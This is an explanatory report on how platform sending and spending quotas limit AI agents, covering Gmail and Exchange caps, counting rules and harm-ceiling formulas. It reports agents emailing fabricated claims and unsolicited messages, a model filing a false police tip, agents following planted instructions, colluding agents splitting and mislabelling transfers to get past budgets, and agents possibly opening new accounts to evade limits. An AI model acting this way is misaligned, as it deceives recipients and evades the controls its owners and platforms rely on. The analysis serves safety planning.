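# Platform action quotas as limits on what AI agents can do

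## What platform action quotas are

A platform action quota is a limit that an online service sets on how many actions an account may take, or how much money it may spend, in a given period. Email providers cap the messages a mailbox can send in a day, social networks cap posts and follows, and advertising systems and payment networks cap spending. Platforms set most of these limits to curb spam and fraud. The limits now restrict AI agents too, because an agent usually has to act online through somebody's account.

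One example is the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which more than fifteen AI models, each with its own computer, pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. According to Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, the organisers give every new agent a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail. Ordinary companies buy the same product for their staff, and it has the same limit for agents as for people. Google lets a paid account send 2,000 messages in any rolling 24 hours, then refuses new ones for up to a day. Until late December 2025 the organisers had no instruction in place against emailing strangers, but Google's limit still applied.

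Some agents do run into such a limit. In *I got rate-limited by my own email provider*, Grove (2026) reports sending more than 5,000 emails in 90 days for a small startup, with no daily cap and no human review, until the mail provider AgentMail throttled the whole account. Grove is itself an AI agent, nobody checked the post before publication, and the post ends by selling guides, so the figures deserve some caution. They average about 55 emails a day, which Gmail's cap would have allowed. Either AgentMail's limit was much tighter or something besides daily volume triggered it, but the post doesn't specify which.

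### The terms

In this report, an AI agent is a language-model system that takes actions through accounts and tools rather than only writing text. As Binksmith describes it, the model receives a prompt with its situation, its notes and recent events, and replies by choosing a tool from a menu, such as typing text or clicking at given coordinates. A server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot and sends it back in a new prompt, and the loop repeats. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, sorts them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and uses the term "action space" for everything an agent's tools allow it to do. A quota limits how often the agent can take the actions in that space.

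The term "action quota" covers only limits that a third-party platform sets. After its trouble with AgentMail, the agent Grove drew up a rule to send at most ten cold emails a day. This rule is not an action quota, because Grove set it for itself.

A platform counts each quota against a unit, which may be a mailbox, an account, an organisation, a card, a merchant, a recipient or a person. Gmail counts by user account, including messages from the user's aliases, people with delegated access and the vacation responder. Microsoft's *New Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) introduced a limit by "tenant", a whole organisation's subscription. Microsoft adds up the outside recipients that everyone in the organisation has emailed over the past 24 hours. The unit determines who is blocked when one sender exceeds the quota. Tony Redmond, in Practical 365's *After March 31, 2025, Exchange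 Online Meters Outbound Email to External Recipients*, worried that one user's careless message to a large distribution list could stop a whole organisation's external email for hours. An agent with a company mailbox could cause the same stoppage.

A hard cap blocks every action beyond a set limit, as Gmail's daily limit and Microsoft's tenant limit do. Other limits trigger a review, a score or a test. Goodman and Rounthwaite, two Microsoft employees, found both kinds when they tried out a new Yahoo account for their 2004 paper on spam, *Stopping Outgoing Spam*. The account could send 150 messages at once, after which Yahoo demanded a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. At 220 messages the account reached a hard cap, an hourly limit that solving a puzzle would not lift.

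### Where the limits came from

Webmail providers were using sending caps by the early 2000s. The best-documented early case is Hotmail, Microsoft's free email service. On 12 March 2003, according to ClickZ's *Hotmail Seeks to Rein-in Spammers*, Microsoft lowered the number of messages a free user could send in 24 hours, reportedly from 500 to 100. Paying subscribers were exempt. Microsoft estimated that the cap would affect less than 1 percent of 110 million active users, according to CBS News' *Microsoft Puts Lid On E-mail* (2003).

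Microsoft set its limit of 100 emails a day by looking at how much mail people send, and that method matters more here than the number. Neowin's *Hotmail restricts outgoing e-mails* records that product manager Lisa Gurry used past usage to estimate that 99 percent of users would find the limit acceptable. She also told CIOL that 100 was well within what an average person would be able to send. The method is sound as long as the senders are people, since someone typing individual emails would need a long day to reach 100. An AI agent can easily send that many every day, and the limit does not constrain it until then.

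In June 2004 an alliance that included Yahoo, Microsoft, EarthLink and America Online also recommended rate limits on outbound mail, along with controls on automated registration and the detection of hijacked computers, according to Microsoft's *Anti-Spam Technical Alliance Publishes Industry Recommendations to Help Stop Spam* (2004). LWN's *Large ISPs ponder spam* gives the recommended limits as 150 recipients an hour and 500 a day, and argues that they would hurt anybody running a mailing list. Personal Gmail accounts are still limited to 500 emails a day, according to Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails*, although Google counts emails and the alliance counted recipients.

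Goodman and Rounthwaite give several reasons for a provider to care about spam that lands in other companies' inboxes. Spam uses the provider's servers, and staff have to handle complaints and close accounts, which probably costs more than the servers. Other mail systems may put the provider on a blocklist, which would also stop its honest customers' mail. The provider's reputation also suffers when its name appears on millions of unwanted messages. Their example of a provider without a cap is EarthLink, which let customers send as much as they liked until it closed their accounts. One spammer used 343 stolen identities to send almost a billion messages before EarthLink caught him. Employees spent 20 to 30 hours a week tracking him.

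Quotas also limit the damage when an account or machine is no longer under its owner's control. The owner of a hijacked computer often doesn't know it is sending spam. In 2005 the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC, joined agencies abroad in a campaign to write to more than 3,000 internet providers, urging them among other things to apply rate limits to email relays. Such a cap works even if nobody has noticed the break-in. Payment networks have a similar reason to limit how fast anyone can use a card, since it may be stolen.

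Platforms still give much the same reasons. Microsoft said its 2025 tenant limit would reduce abuse and keep the service available to all users. X (formerly Twitter) says its limits on posts, follows and messages reduce strain on its systems. Fortune (2023) reported that X introduced a daily cap on direct messages from unverified accounts to reduce spam. None of these explanations mentions AI agents, so any protection the limits give against them is a by-product.

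### Why an agent cannot argue with them

The by-product is useful mainly because the platform does the counting, outside the model. The controls that the AI Village's organisers built depend instead on the model reading an instruction and following it. In December 2025 they changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. Later they added a tool through which an agent must request approval before it contacts a real person. If the organisers refuse, Binksmith writes, the agent receives a prompt telling it not to go ahead. A model that forgets, misreads or reasons its way around these instructions can still send the message.

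Google keeps its count on its own servers. It applies the limit after the agent has decided to send a message, and refuses the message whatever the agent believed or intended. The builder cannot lift the refusal by rewriting the prompt or the code, and a bug in the code cannot lift it either. Switching tools within the same account does not help. X, for example, counts actions from the web, phones and its programming interface together. Quotas are external in the sense that they work independently of the agent. This makes them valuable as safeguards, because the faults that make an agent dangerous do not disable them.

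However, a quota limits actions only within the unit it counts, such as a single account. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, points out that the Village agents have free use of a computer, so nothing would prevent one from opening a browser and registering a webmail account elsewhere. The new account would have its own limit and a count of zero. More simply, owners can buy higher limits on many platforms. But changing the agent can't raise the limit on a given account.

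### What a count leaves out

A message counter records that an agent sent a message, but not why the agent sent it, whether its contents were true, or what happened to the person who read it.

In late 2025, four agents in the AI Village, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, promoting tools and games they had made. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. One agent correctly noted that the charity Heifer International had turned down a benefits screening tool, but tens of emails later it was telling other organisations that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. A sending quota would not have stopped the agents, since their combined output over the two weeks was 15 percent of what a single paid Workspace mailbox may send in one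 day. Only a few dozen emails reached a person, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

The case Willison investigated is smaller still. On Christmas Day 2025 the organisers had set the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and one of them emailed a long thank-you note to Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language. Pike was furious and said so in public. The agent had sent three such notes to well-known programmers in half an hour, which is too few for a daily cap to stop unless the cap is too low for a person to live with.

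Besides quotas, platforms run other checks that relate more closely to content. Google may permanently restrict accounts that send spam, and it can suspend sending from a personal Gmail account when a large number of its messages bounce. The bounce rule might eventually have caught agents writing to invented addresses. These checks also have gaps, since a polite, false email to a real address would pass the bounce check.

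### Legitimate, malfunctioning and misused agents

How much a quota helps depends on whether an agent is legitimate, malfunctioning or misused. A legitimate agent is authorised by its owner and does what the owner asked. A malfunctioning agent is also authorised, but it acts against its owner's wishes, either through its own error or because an outsider has manipulated it. A misused agent has an operator who intends the harm. These definitions depend on what the owner or operator wants, and the person on the receiving end may see things differently. The agent that wrote to Pike was legitimate that day because it was doing roughly what its organisers had asked, even though it was unwelcome.

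A quota is mostly a hindrance to a legitimate agent. It restricts work that is harmless but exceeds what one person would do, much as the caps of 2003 and 2004 restricted party invitations and mailing lists. An agent working in its owner's mailbox also shares the owner's quota, so if it uses up the day's allowance, the owner cannot send anything for up to 24 hours. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a gentler approach for websites. Sites would slow agents down by default, where many now block them, and an agent that proves whom it represents would inherit that person's subscription. Each publisher would still set its own limits, so the proposal leaves open what a fair allowance for software would be.

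Quotas work best against malfunctioning agents. An agent stuck in a loop that keeps sending the same invoice is not trying to stay under the limit or get around it. It reaches the cap, the platform refuses the next action, and the owner may learn from the error that something is wrong. Quotas catch only faults that produce too many actions. They also become less effective as agents become more resourceful, because a capable agent still pursuing its mistaken task may treat the error as an obstacle and look for another account.

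Someone misusing an agent can read the published limits and plan around them. Goodman and Rounthwaite found that lowering an already low daily cap on email barely reduces the number of messages a spammer can send from each account. Suppose a spammer sends D messages a day from an account, each message draws a complaint with probability p, and the provider takes L days to act on a complaint. When D is small, the account sends on average about LD + 1/p messages before it closes. They roughly estimated one complaint per 1,000 messages and a lag of two days. With Hotmail's cap of 100, that gives about 1,200 messages per account. Halving the cap to 50 reduces the total only to about 1,100, because the account lasts about 22 days instead of 12. The spammer has to run more accounts at once but pays nearly the same per message, though Goodman and Rounthwaite acknowledge that this may still deter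 someone with few resources. When caps are in the thousands, lowering them does reduce the total, because a spammer can send many messages before the provider acts on a complaint. Gmail's present limit for paid accounts is in that range.

Agents' combined actions can be a problem even if no single agent breaks a limit. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) considers an internet that handles agent traffic easily, so platforms have no grounds to restrict agents by cost or volume, but that moves too fast for people to use. A quota applies to one counting unit over one period. Other people experience the cumulative impact, which is the total effect of all of an agent's or operator's actions over time and across accounts. How much cumulative impact can an agent have while each of its accounts stays within its limits?

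## How a quota translates into a ceiling on harm

Calculating a ceiling on harm from a quota requires a few more numbers. It also requires the platform's counting rules, because "500 a day" allows different amounts under different rules.

### Counting rules

A fixed window is the simplest rule. The platform keeps one counter for each account, adds one for every action, and refuses further actions once the counter reaches the limit, Q. The counter resets to zero at a set time, such as midnight. An agent can exploit the reset by sending 500 emails at 11:59 p.m. and 500 more at 12:01 a.m., which makes 1,000 in about two minutes under a limit of 500 a day. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) describes this doubling as the main flaw of fixed windows. The agent can't exceed 2Q actions in any period as long as the window, because such a period overlaps at most two windows. The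 excess doesn't build up over longer periods. Any 30-day period overlaps at most 31 daily windows, so the agent can send at most 15,500 emails in that time.

A sliding window, also called a rolling window, closes the gap at the reset. The platform stores the time of each recent action. When a new request arrives, it deletes times more than 24 hours old, counts the rest, and refuses the request if the count has reached Q. No 24-hour period can then contain more than Q actions. Gmail counts this way. Sliding windows use more memory than fixed ones. By Guan's figures, a fixed window takes 16 bytes per user, while a sliding window takes 8 bytes for every action the limit allows. For a million users with a limit of 100, a fixed window needs 16 megabytes and a sliding window needs 800. With a limit of 2,000, the sliding window needs 16 gigabytes.

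The wording of a limit doesn't always show whether the count resets on a fixed clock or covers a sliding period. Nylas, a company whose software connects applications to mailboxes, advises owners to cap their own agents at 50 emails an hour and 200 a day. Its guide recommends resetting the count on a fixed clock, but its sample code counts over a sliding 24 hours. An agent could send 400 emails in the eight hours around midnight under the fixed clock, but no more than 200 in any 24 hours under the sample code.

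A token bucket works differently. Each account has a bucket that holds at most b tokens and refills at a steady rate of r tokens an hour. An action uses up a token, and the platform refuses the action if the bucket is empty. Guan gives Amazon's API Gateway as an example, and adds that a platform can charge several tokens for a more expensive action. In any period T, an account can take at most

b + rT actions.

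An account starts with at most b tokens, gains rT more over a period of length T, and uses one per action, so it can take at most b + rT actions in that period. *RFC 2211 Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard for network traffic, applies the same bound to the data a sender may transmit over any period. If b is 100 and r is 20 an hour, an agent can take 100 + 20 × 24 = 580 actions in the first day and 480 a day after that. It can stop for five hours to refill the bucket and then take another 100 actions in a burst, but it loses the 100 actions it could have taken while waiting. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, shows this limit on a graph where the sender's running total never crosses a straight line that starts at b and rises at the refill rate.

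The table compares the most that one account can do under each rule.

| Rule | Any 2 minutes | Any 24 hours | Any 30 days | Any 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 500 a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15,500 | 183,000 |
| Sliding window, 500 in 24 hours | 500 | 500 | 15,000 | 182,500 |
| Token bucket, b = 100, r = 20 an hour | 100 | 580 | 14,500 | 175,300 |

The choice of rule matters a great deal for a two-minute burst and hardly at all over a year.

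### Speed and total

Every total in the table keeps growing with time, because a daily cap limits how fast an agent can act but not how much it does overall. At 500 emails a day, an account sends 15,000 in 30 days and 182,500 in a year. Google allows a paid account 2,000 a day, which comes to 730,000 a year.

Someone misusing an agent can get more harmful actions past a quota by spreading them over several periods. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a company whose AI agents place orders with suppliers, and tested a budget shared by all of them. An attacker who spread a campaign over three budget periods got 72 percent of it through, because the budget refilled each time. A platform worried about both bursts and slow campaigns therefore needs a short-period limit for the first and a long-period limit for the second.

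The total is finite only if something stops the activity. Suppose that harmful activity runs for some detection time before someone notices and stops it. Then

harm before intervention ≤ quota × detection time × greatest harm per action.

Suppose an agent sends 500 unwanted emails a day, and each wastes at most one minute of somebody's time. If its owner takes 30 days to stop it, the ceiling is 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours. If the owner takes three days, the ceiling falls to 25 hours. The actual harm may be far lower, since many messages may never reach anyone, as happened with the AI Village agents' emails to made-up addresses.

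For a sliding window, the formula uses the detection time in whole windows, rounded up. A fixed window needs one extra window. For a token bucket, the maximum number of actions is b + rT, where b is the bucket's capacity, r is its refill rate and T is the detection time. If an owner notices a fault after one hour, the agent may already have used its full daily quota, which is a good reason to add an hourly cap. With the caps that Nylas suggests, an agent caught within an hour has sent up to about 50 emails, or 100 if the hourly count resets in between. Google's daily limit alone would allow 2,000.

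### Detection time

Stopping an agent can be quick once someone has decided to do it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for halting the company's research models, stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Noticing the problem can take far longer. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to the Philadelphia police while making up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. No quota would have helped in that case, because the model acted only once, but an agent limited to 500 emails a day could send up to 40,500 in the same period.

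There is much better data on people who defraud their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found that the median fraud lasted 12 months and cost the victim $9,400 a month. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds discovered within six months, $100,000 for those that took seven to twelve months, and $1.115 million for the 5 percent that lasted more than five years. Owners and executives steal faster than junior staff and their frauds also last longer, so time probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the pattern fits the formula. ACFE also found that active methods such as monitoring can uncover a fraud up to four times faster than waiting for the police or an accident to reveal it.

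A malfunctioning agent should be easier to catch than an embezzler because it doesn't conceal what it is doing, but it can do its damage faster. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents from public issue trackers in which AI agents ran up unexpected bills, usually for model use. The most common mechanism in the wider collection was a retry loop, where the agent repeats a failing step and pays a few cents each time. The largest loss a single user reported was about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the collection shows that such failures recur but not how common they are. Many of the available remedies were alerts that arrive after the money is spent.

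Mohammadi's simulation suggests that a late alert does little to limit harm. A sudden price rise prompted 50 purchasing agents to buy at once, and with no overall limit they reached 2.4 times the company's risk limit. An automatic brake that stopped all buying when losses reached the risk limit held them to 1.03 times that limit if it saw the losses instantly. When its information was delayed by as long as the whole burst of buying lasted, they reached 2.2 times the limit, because they had already placed most of their orders.

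Quota and detection time aren't always independent. In Goodman and Rounthwaite's model of spam, a lower quota keeps each account open for longer. The formula still holds, but halving the quota in the calculation without raising the detection time overestimates the benefit. If the owner finds a fault on a fixed schedule, such as a weekly look at the sent folder, detection time doesn't depend on the quota, so halving the quota halves the ceiling.

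### The general bound

An operator with several accounts gets a quota for each one, so the general form is

total harm ≤ number of accounts × quota × time × greatest harm per action.

The agent that could waste up to 250 hours of other people's time with one account could waste up to 2,500 with ten. The bound holds only if the platforms count actions on every route to the harm, the caps are hard, the operator can obtain only a limited number of accounts, and no single action can do more than a known amount of harm.

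Most agents can act through more than one route. If an agent can send email, post on a social network and make payments, the ceiling is the sum of three such products, one for each tool. If any tool has no limit, neither does the sum. A single service can also leave some actions uncounted. Microsoft's tenant limit counts only recipients outside the organisation, so that limit would not stop a faulty agent from flooding its owner's colleagues with email. When platforms leave a route uncounted, the ceiling still holds for the counted routes but does not limit the agent's total impact.

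Caps can be soft. If reaching the limit triggers a review, the ceiling depends on how quickly and how well the reviewer works. Other limits only sort traffic. Wroclawski's network standard uses a token bucket to decide which data gets guaranteed service, but also requires the network to try to deliver the excess if it has room. The sender is then entitled to b + rT but can exceed it.

Agents can also exceed a supposedly hard cap because of how programmers built it. If two requests arrive together and the system checks the count for both before recording either, both may pass when there is room for only one. Khan tested this with agents that ran in parallel and shared one budget. Without coordination, spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. With a lock that let only one agent at a time check and update the budget, it never did. The problem is harder on large platforms, which spread their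 counting over many servers. Guan combines the check and the update into one indivisible step, but keeps the service running when servers lose contact, even if their counts briefly disagree. A small overrun hardly matters for a spam limit in the thousands, but it would matter more for a cap of three large transfers.

The number of accounts has the most direct effect. In Mohammadi's simulation, every agent had its own limits, including a maximum of $50,000 per order, and no agent ever broke them. The company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Ten agents stayed within that, but 50 reached 2.4 times the tolerance, 200 reached 9.7 times and 1,000 reached 48 times, almost exactly in proportion to their number. Mohammadi set the demand and the size of the orders, but the proportionality follows from the limits being separate. If an operator can keep adding accounts, there is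 no ceiling on the total, and in practice it is limited by the price of another account.

A quota limits total harm only if the harm each action can do is also limited. Of the conditions for a ceiling on harm, this one depends least on the platform. For example, a limit of one email a day does not protect a company if that email contains its passwords.

### Headroom

Headroom is the quota divided by what an ordinary human user does in the same period. It measures how much more an agent could do than the account's owner before the platform refuses an action.

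Hotmail's 2003 cap allows a rough estimate of headroom. Microsoft expected fewer than 1 percent of users to need more than 100 emails a day. Someone who sends 100 a day would have a headroom of 5 under the current limit for personal Gmail accounts and 20 under the limit for paid ones, and nearly everyone else would have more. Hotmail's users in 2003 were mostly not writing business mail, though, and an office worker today may send many more emails than they did. Assuming a round figure of 40 a day for an office worker, the headroom on a paid account is 50.

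People rarely come near such limits because writing takes time and they need to sleep and do other things. Sending 2,000 emails in 24 hours means sending one every 43 seconds. That is an ordinary workload for an agent, which can repeat it the next day, though it won't always have a reason to. The reported volume of the startup agent Grove would have used less than 3 percent of a paid Gmail account's allowance. But a quota has to be judged by what it permits, because a retry loop or a spammer will use all of it.

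This also affects the platform as a whole. Platforms can offer generous limits because they expect most users to leave them unused. Wroclawski's standard makes the assumption explicit for networks: an operator may promise more capacity in total than it has, but only when it is quite sure that actual use will stay below the sum of the promises. Agents weaken that assurance. If a share f of accounts run agents at full quota, the rest behave as before, and the headroom is H, total volume grows by a factor of

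1 + f(H − 1).

With a headroom of 50, agents on 2 percent of accounts would almost double the platform's traffic, and agents on 10 percent would multiply it by 5.9. In both cases, every account would still be within its limit.

The extra traffic may also come all at once, since agents that see the same information tend to do the same thing. Mohammadi examined records from AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in the material they work on. On average, a planted instruction led 84 percent of the agents that saw it to take the same external action, even though their owners had given them different tasks. A platform that plans for average use could be unprepared for such a burst.

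### Caps on counts and caps on money

A cap on the number of payments limits financial loss only if each payment also has a maximum. Ten payments a day of up to $500 each could cost $5,000 a day, but without the $500 maximum, the possible loss is unlimited. A cap of $1,000 a day on total spending limits the direct loss to that amount, however many payments the agent makes. It needs no separate maximum per payment because it already limits the money that can be lost.

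*RATION* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may access, separates these kinds of limit when it turns a user's request into rules. One rule caps the value of a single action. Another caps a total, either the number of actions or an accumulated amount. An owner who tells an agent to buy up to three train tickets and spend no more than $200 has set both kinds of total, and the agent must stop at whichever it reaches first.

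A cap on total spending is much harder to get around by splitting a large payment into small ones than a cap on each purchase. In one of Mohammadi's tests, colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the limit on each purchase, and the whole sum went through. A shared budget of $250,000 let through $459,000, however finely they divided the transfer. The total exceeded the budget because the system counted only 52 percent of each purchase's price against it, a cautious estimate of what the company would lose after refunds and cancellations.

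Charging by expected loss helps legitimate agents, since a cancelled draft order costs little and a signed long-term contract may cost its full value. In tests that mixed refundable and final payments, it let agents carry out 1.8 times as much business as a cap on face value. But this method depends on someone labelling the payments correctly. When the colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, the company exceeded its risk limit in 77 percent of runs. A cap on face value is cruder but doesn't require anyone to predict which payments will be refunded.

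A money cap is easiest to enforce when the price is known in advance, as it is for most purchases. The cost of a call to a language model depends on how much the model writes, so a system that wants a hard cap has to set aside an estimated amount before each call. Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost. That keeps spending under the cap, but it can also stop a legitimate agent with much of its money unspent. Money caps also don't limit harm that doesn't depend on how much the agent spends. An agent can send thousands of false emails for almost nothing, so a limit on the number of messages is more useful there.

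## Email sending limits

### Google's limits on each mailbox

Google applies several limits to each Workspace mailbox over the same rolling 24 hours, and a sender has to stay within every one. Google gives these figures:

| What Google counts | Paid account | Trial account |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,000 | 500 |
| Total recipients | 10,000 | no separate figure |
| External recipients | 3,000 | no separate figure |
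| Different recipients | 3,000 | no separate figure |
| Different external recipients | 2,000 | 500 |

An external recipient is an address outside the organisation's primary domain. Google counts the recipients of every message towards the total recipient limit, so five messages to the same ten people use 50 of that limit but only ten of the limit on different recipients.

The recipient limits stop an agent from getting around the message limit by putting many strangers on each email. Google allows up to 500 external addresses on one email, so four emails could reach 2,000 strangers, at which point the limit on different external recipients would stop the agent. The message limit would stop it at the same point if it wrote to each stranger separately. The limits protect a single recipient much less. If a faulty agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps writing to the same customer, that customer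 counts as only one different recipient. The limits would let 2,000 emails through to that customer in a day, unless a spam filter caught them first.

Google's block on sending from a mailbox lasts up to 24 hours. The mailbox still receives mail during that time and Google's other services still work, so an agent can continue the rest of its task and may find another way to contact people. Google has closed one such route for trial accounts. Trial users who have reached the email limit can still share documents with outsiders, but Google doesn't notify the outsiders by email.

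After a customer converts a trial to a paid subscription, Google raises the sending limits only once the customer's domain has paid it at least $100 in total. The increase can then take up to 75 days. Someone who wants to misuse a new account at the higher limits therefore has to pay first and may have to wait.

### Microsoft's limit on whole organisations

Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) sets the number of external recipients an organisation may email in any 24 hours at

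500 × licences^0.7 + 9,500.

With one licence, the limit is 500 + 9,500 = 10,000. With 100 licences, 100^0.7 is about 25.12, so the limit is 12,559 + 9,500 = 22,059. With 10,000 licences, 10,000^0.7 is about 630.96, so the limit is 315,479 + 9,500 = 324,979. The last column of the table shows what the same licences would allow if each belonged to a separate organisation.

| Licences | External recipients a day | Per licence | As separate one-licence organisations |
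|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 22,059 | 221 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 324,979 | 32 | 100,000,000 |

The allowance per licence falls as an organisation adds licences, partly because all licences share the fixed 9,500 recipients, which comes to 95 each at 100 licences and about one each at 10,000. The rest of the allowance grows with the number of licences raised to the power of 0.7, so doubling the licences increases that part by only 62 percent.

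The formula suits ordinary office mail, though Microsoft doesn't explain why it chose it. In a company of one, a single newsletter may account for nearly all the day's email, and the limit has to allow that. In a company of 10,000, most people send little on the day that a few send a lot, so the total stays closer to the average. If the limit grew in proportion to size, a large company would have an enormous unused allowance that one hijacked account or faulty agent could use.

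As a result, large organisations have little room to send more email. If each employee emails 20 external recipients a day, the daily limit is 500 times current use for a one-person company, 11 times for a company with 100 licences and 1.6 times for one with 10,000. If every employee of the largest company had an agent that sent as much external mail as they did, the company would try to reach 400,000 recipients a day but would hit its limit at about 325,000. The two smaller companies could double their mail and stay well below their limits.

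When an organisation reaches its limit on external recipients, Microsoft blocks all its external mail until the count for the past 24 hours falls below the limit. In Microsoft's example, an organisation with one licence emails 6,000 external recipients at 6 a.m. and 4,000 at 3 p.m. This uses up its limit of 10,000, so it can't send external mail again until 6 a.m. the next day, when the first 6,000 drop out of the count. Unlike Google's limit on different recipients, this limit counts 1,000 messages to the same external recipient as 1,000. Microsoft also has a separate daily limit for each mailbox, and cancelled plans for a stricter mailbox limit on external mail.

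A formula that allows small organisations more recipients per licence also gives spammers a reason to create many small organisations. A hundred organisations with one licence each could email about 45 times as many people a day as one organisation with 100 licences. Trial organisations cost even less, and each could email 5,000 external recipients a day.

Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) tightened the limits on external recipients for trial and new organisations, in a rollout planned for mid-September to the end of November 2026. A trial organisation gets 500 external recipients a day. A new organisation gets 10 percent of its normal quota until it is 31 days old, then 25 percent through day 60. With one licence, a new organisation can email 1,000 external recipients a day in the first month and 2,500 in the second. Its maximum over the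 first 60 days falls from 600,000 to roughly 105,000.

The change mainly gives Microsoft more time to catch spammers. If Microsoft takes ten days to notice a spammer in a new one-licence organisation, the spammer can reach 10,000 recipients instead of 100,000. Anyone willing to wait can still gain by splitting their sending across organisations, because a hundred new one-licence organisations could together email 100,000 recipients a day at first, and a million a day once they were more than 60 days old. The limit also restricts honest new businesses. Microsoft suggests that organisations near their quota buy more licences or use a bulk email service, but a second licence adds only 312 recipients a day for an established one-person company, and about 31 a day for one in its first month.

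Microsoft also changed the formula for schools and universities, which can get licences free, by lowering the exponent applied to free licences from 0.7 to 0.3. For a university with 10,000 free licences and no paid ones, the limit drops from about 325,000 external recipients a day to about 17,400. Without the change, free licences could have provided a large quota at little cost, both to the university's own agents and to anyone who broke into its accounts.

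### Limits that depend on complaints and bounces

Volume limits apply equally to wanted and unwanted mail, so some providers also monitor how recipients and their mail systems respond. Nylas, which runs mailboxes for AI agents, lists its thresholds in *Agent Account usage limits*. If 5 percent of an account's recent emails bounce, Nylas puts the account under review, and at 10 percent it stops the account from sending. Complaint rates of 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent trigger the same two steps. Nylas can also pause an account whose bounce or complaint rate stays high during a review.

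Only hard bounces (emails to addresses that don't exist) count. A complaint means a recipient marked the email as spam or moved it to junk, and Nylas learns of it only if the recipient's mail provider reports it. A paused account stays paused until Nylas clears it, so the pause is a stronger safeguard than a daily quota, which lets a malfunctioning agent start again the next day even if no one has fixed the fault.

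The bounce rule would probably have stopped the AI Village agents that emailed invented addresses, because their bounce rate must have been far above 10 percent.

Complaint thresholds are harder to set. Nylas reviews an account at one complaint per 1,000 messages, which is Goodman and Rounthwaite's rough estimate of the rate for spam, and stops the account at five per 1,000. A sender whose emails are polite and relevant may draw half that many complaints as spam does and count as healthy at any volume. It could send a million unwanted emails and draw 500 complaints without being paused. A small sender can exceed both thresholds with a single complaint, because one complaint per 100 emails is a rate of 1 percent.

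Google also sets a threshold for spam reports. According to *Maximizing Email Engagement*, a page from the marketing software company Aampe, Google treats anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts as a bulk sender. Many companies struggle to keep spam reports below 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and their mail ends up in the spam or promotions folder. Google's guidelines tell smaller senders to stay below 0.3 percent too, so the rule covers an agent using a single Workspace mailbox.

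An account's reputation can also raise its limit. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, starts new email accounts on a low daily quota and increases it as they build a record of good behaviour and successful delivery. This slows down a spammer with a new account but offers less protection against an agent that works well for months and then malfunctions, because by then the agent has a larger quota.

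### Mail services built for agents

Several companies now sell mailboxes specifically for AI agents, arguing in part that ordinary providers don't want such customers. Singh writes in *What to do if Gmail bans your AI agent* that Gmail often suspends accounts used by agents because automation looks like abuse, and recommends moving to AgentMail. The article appears on AgentMail's own blog, so it isn't a neutral source on how often this happens. Kim writes in *agent.email* that AgentMail built a page where agents can sign up for mailboxes themselves, after noticing that agents were finding its documentation and getting lost in it.

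Nylas (2026) made its agent mailboxes generally available in June 2026. The plans below are from Nylas and from AgentMail's *What are the rate limits?*.

| Plan | Mailboxes | Emails a month | Daily limit per mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nylas, free | 3 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Nylas, paid | 20 included | 10,000 included | none |
| AgentMail, free | 3 | 3,000 | none listed |
| AgentMail, Developer | 10 | 10,000 | none listed |
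| AgentMail, Startup | 150 | 150,000 | none listed |

The free Nylas plan has a hard cap of 3,000 emails a month. Three mailboxes each sending 200 emails a day would reach it in five days and could send nothing more until the next month. On the paid plan, Nylas charges for extra emails instead of refusing them. The remaining volume limit is five send requests a second across the organisation, or 432,000 emails a day. That is 216 times what Google allows a paid mailbox, so a paying customer's agents will probably reach the owner's budget limit first.

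Owners can set a lower daily cap, which Nylas enforces. Nylas advises them to do this before anything else, because a runaway loop is the most damaging failure. The cap is reliable as long as the agent can't change it.

A quota can also make a legitimate agent fail without noticing. When a Nylas mailbox is over its daily quota, an agent can still create a calendar event, but Nylas silently skips the invitation email. The agent may then report that it has arranged a meeting that nobody else knows about.

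Grove, the startup agent whose account AgentMail throttled, sent 5,000 emails in 90 days. That is about 1,700 a month, which is within the limit of even AgentMail's free plan. Unless Grove sent most of them in a short burst, volume alone probably doesn't explain the throttling.

AgentMail also advises customers to spread their mail across inboxes, for example by sending 10 emails from each of 100 inboxes instead of 1,000 from one. AgentMail says this improves delivery and avoids the limits that mailbox providers place on each address. All 1,000 emails still count toward AgentMail's own monthly quota, which applies to the customer as a whole. But a receiving provider that counts by address would count only 10 emails from each sender, no more than a person might send.

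This is evidence of how the market responds to quotas. A company that sells mailboxes has a commercial incentive to present a per-address limit as a reason to buy more addresses. But M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse, lists using multiple sending accounts to bypass limits as deceptive, according to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*.

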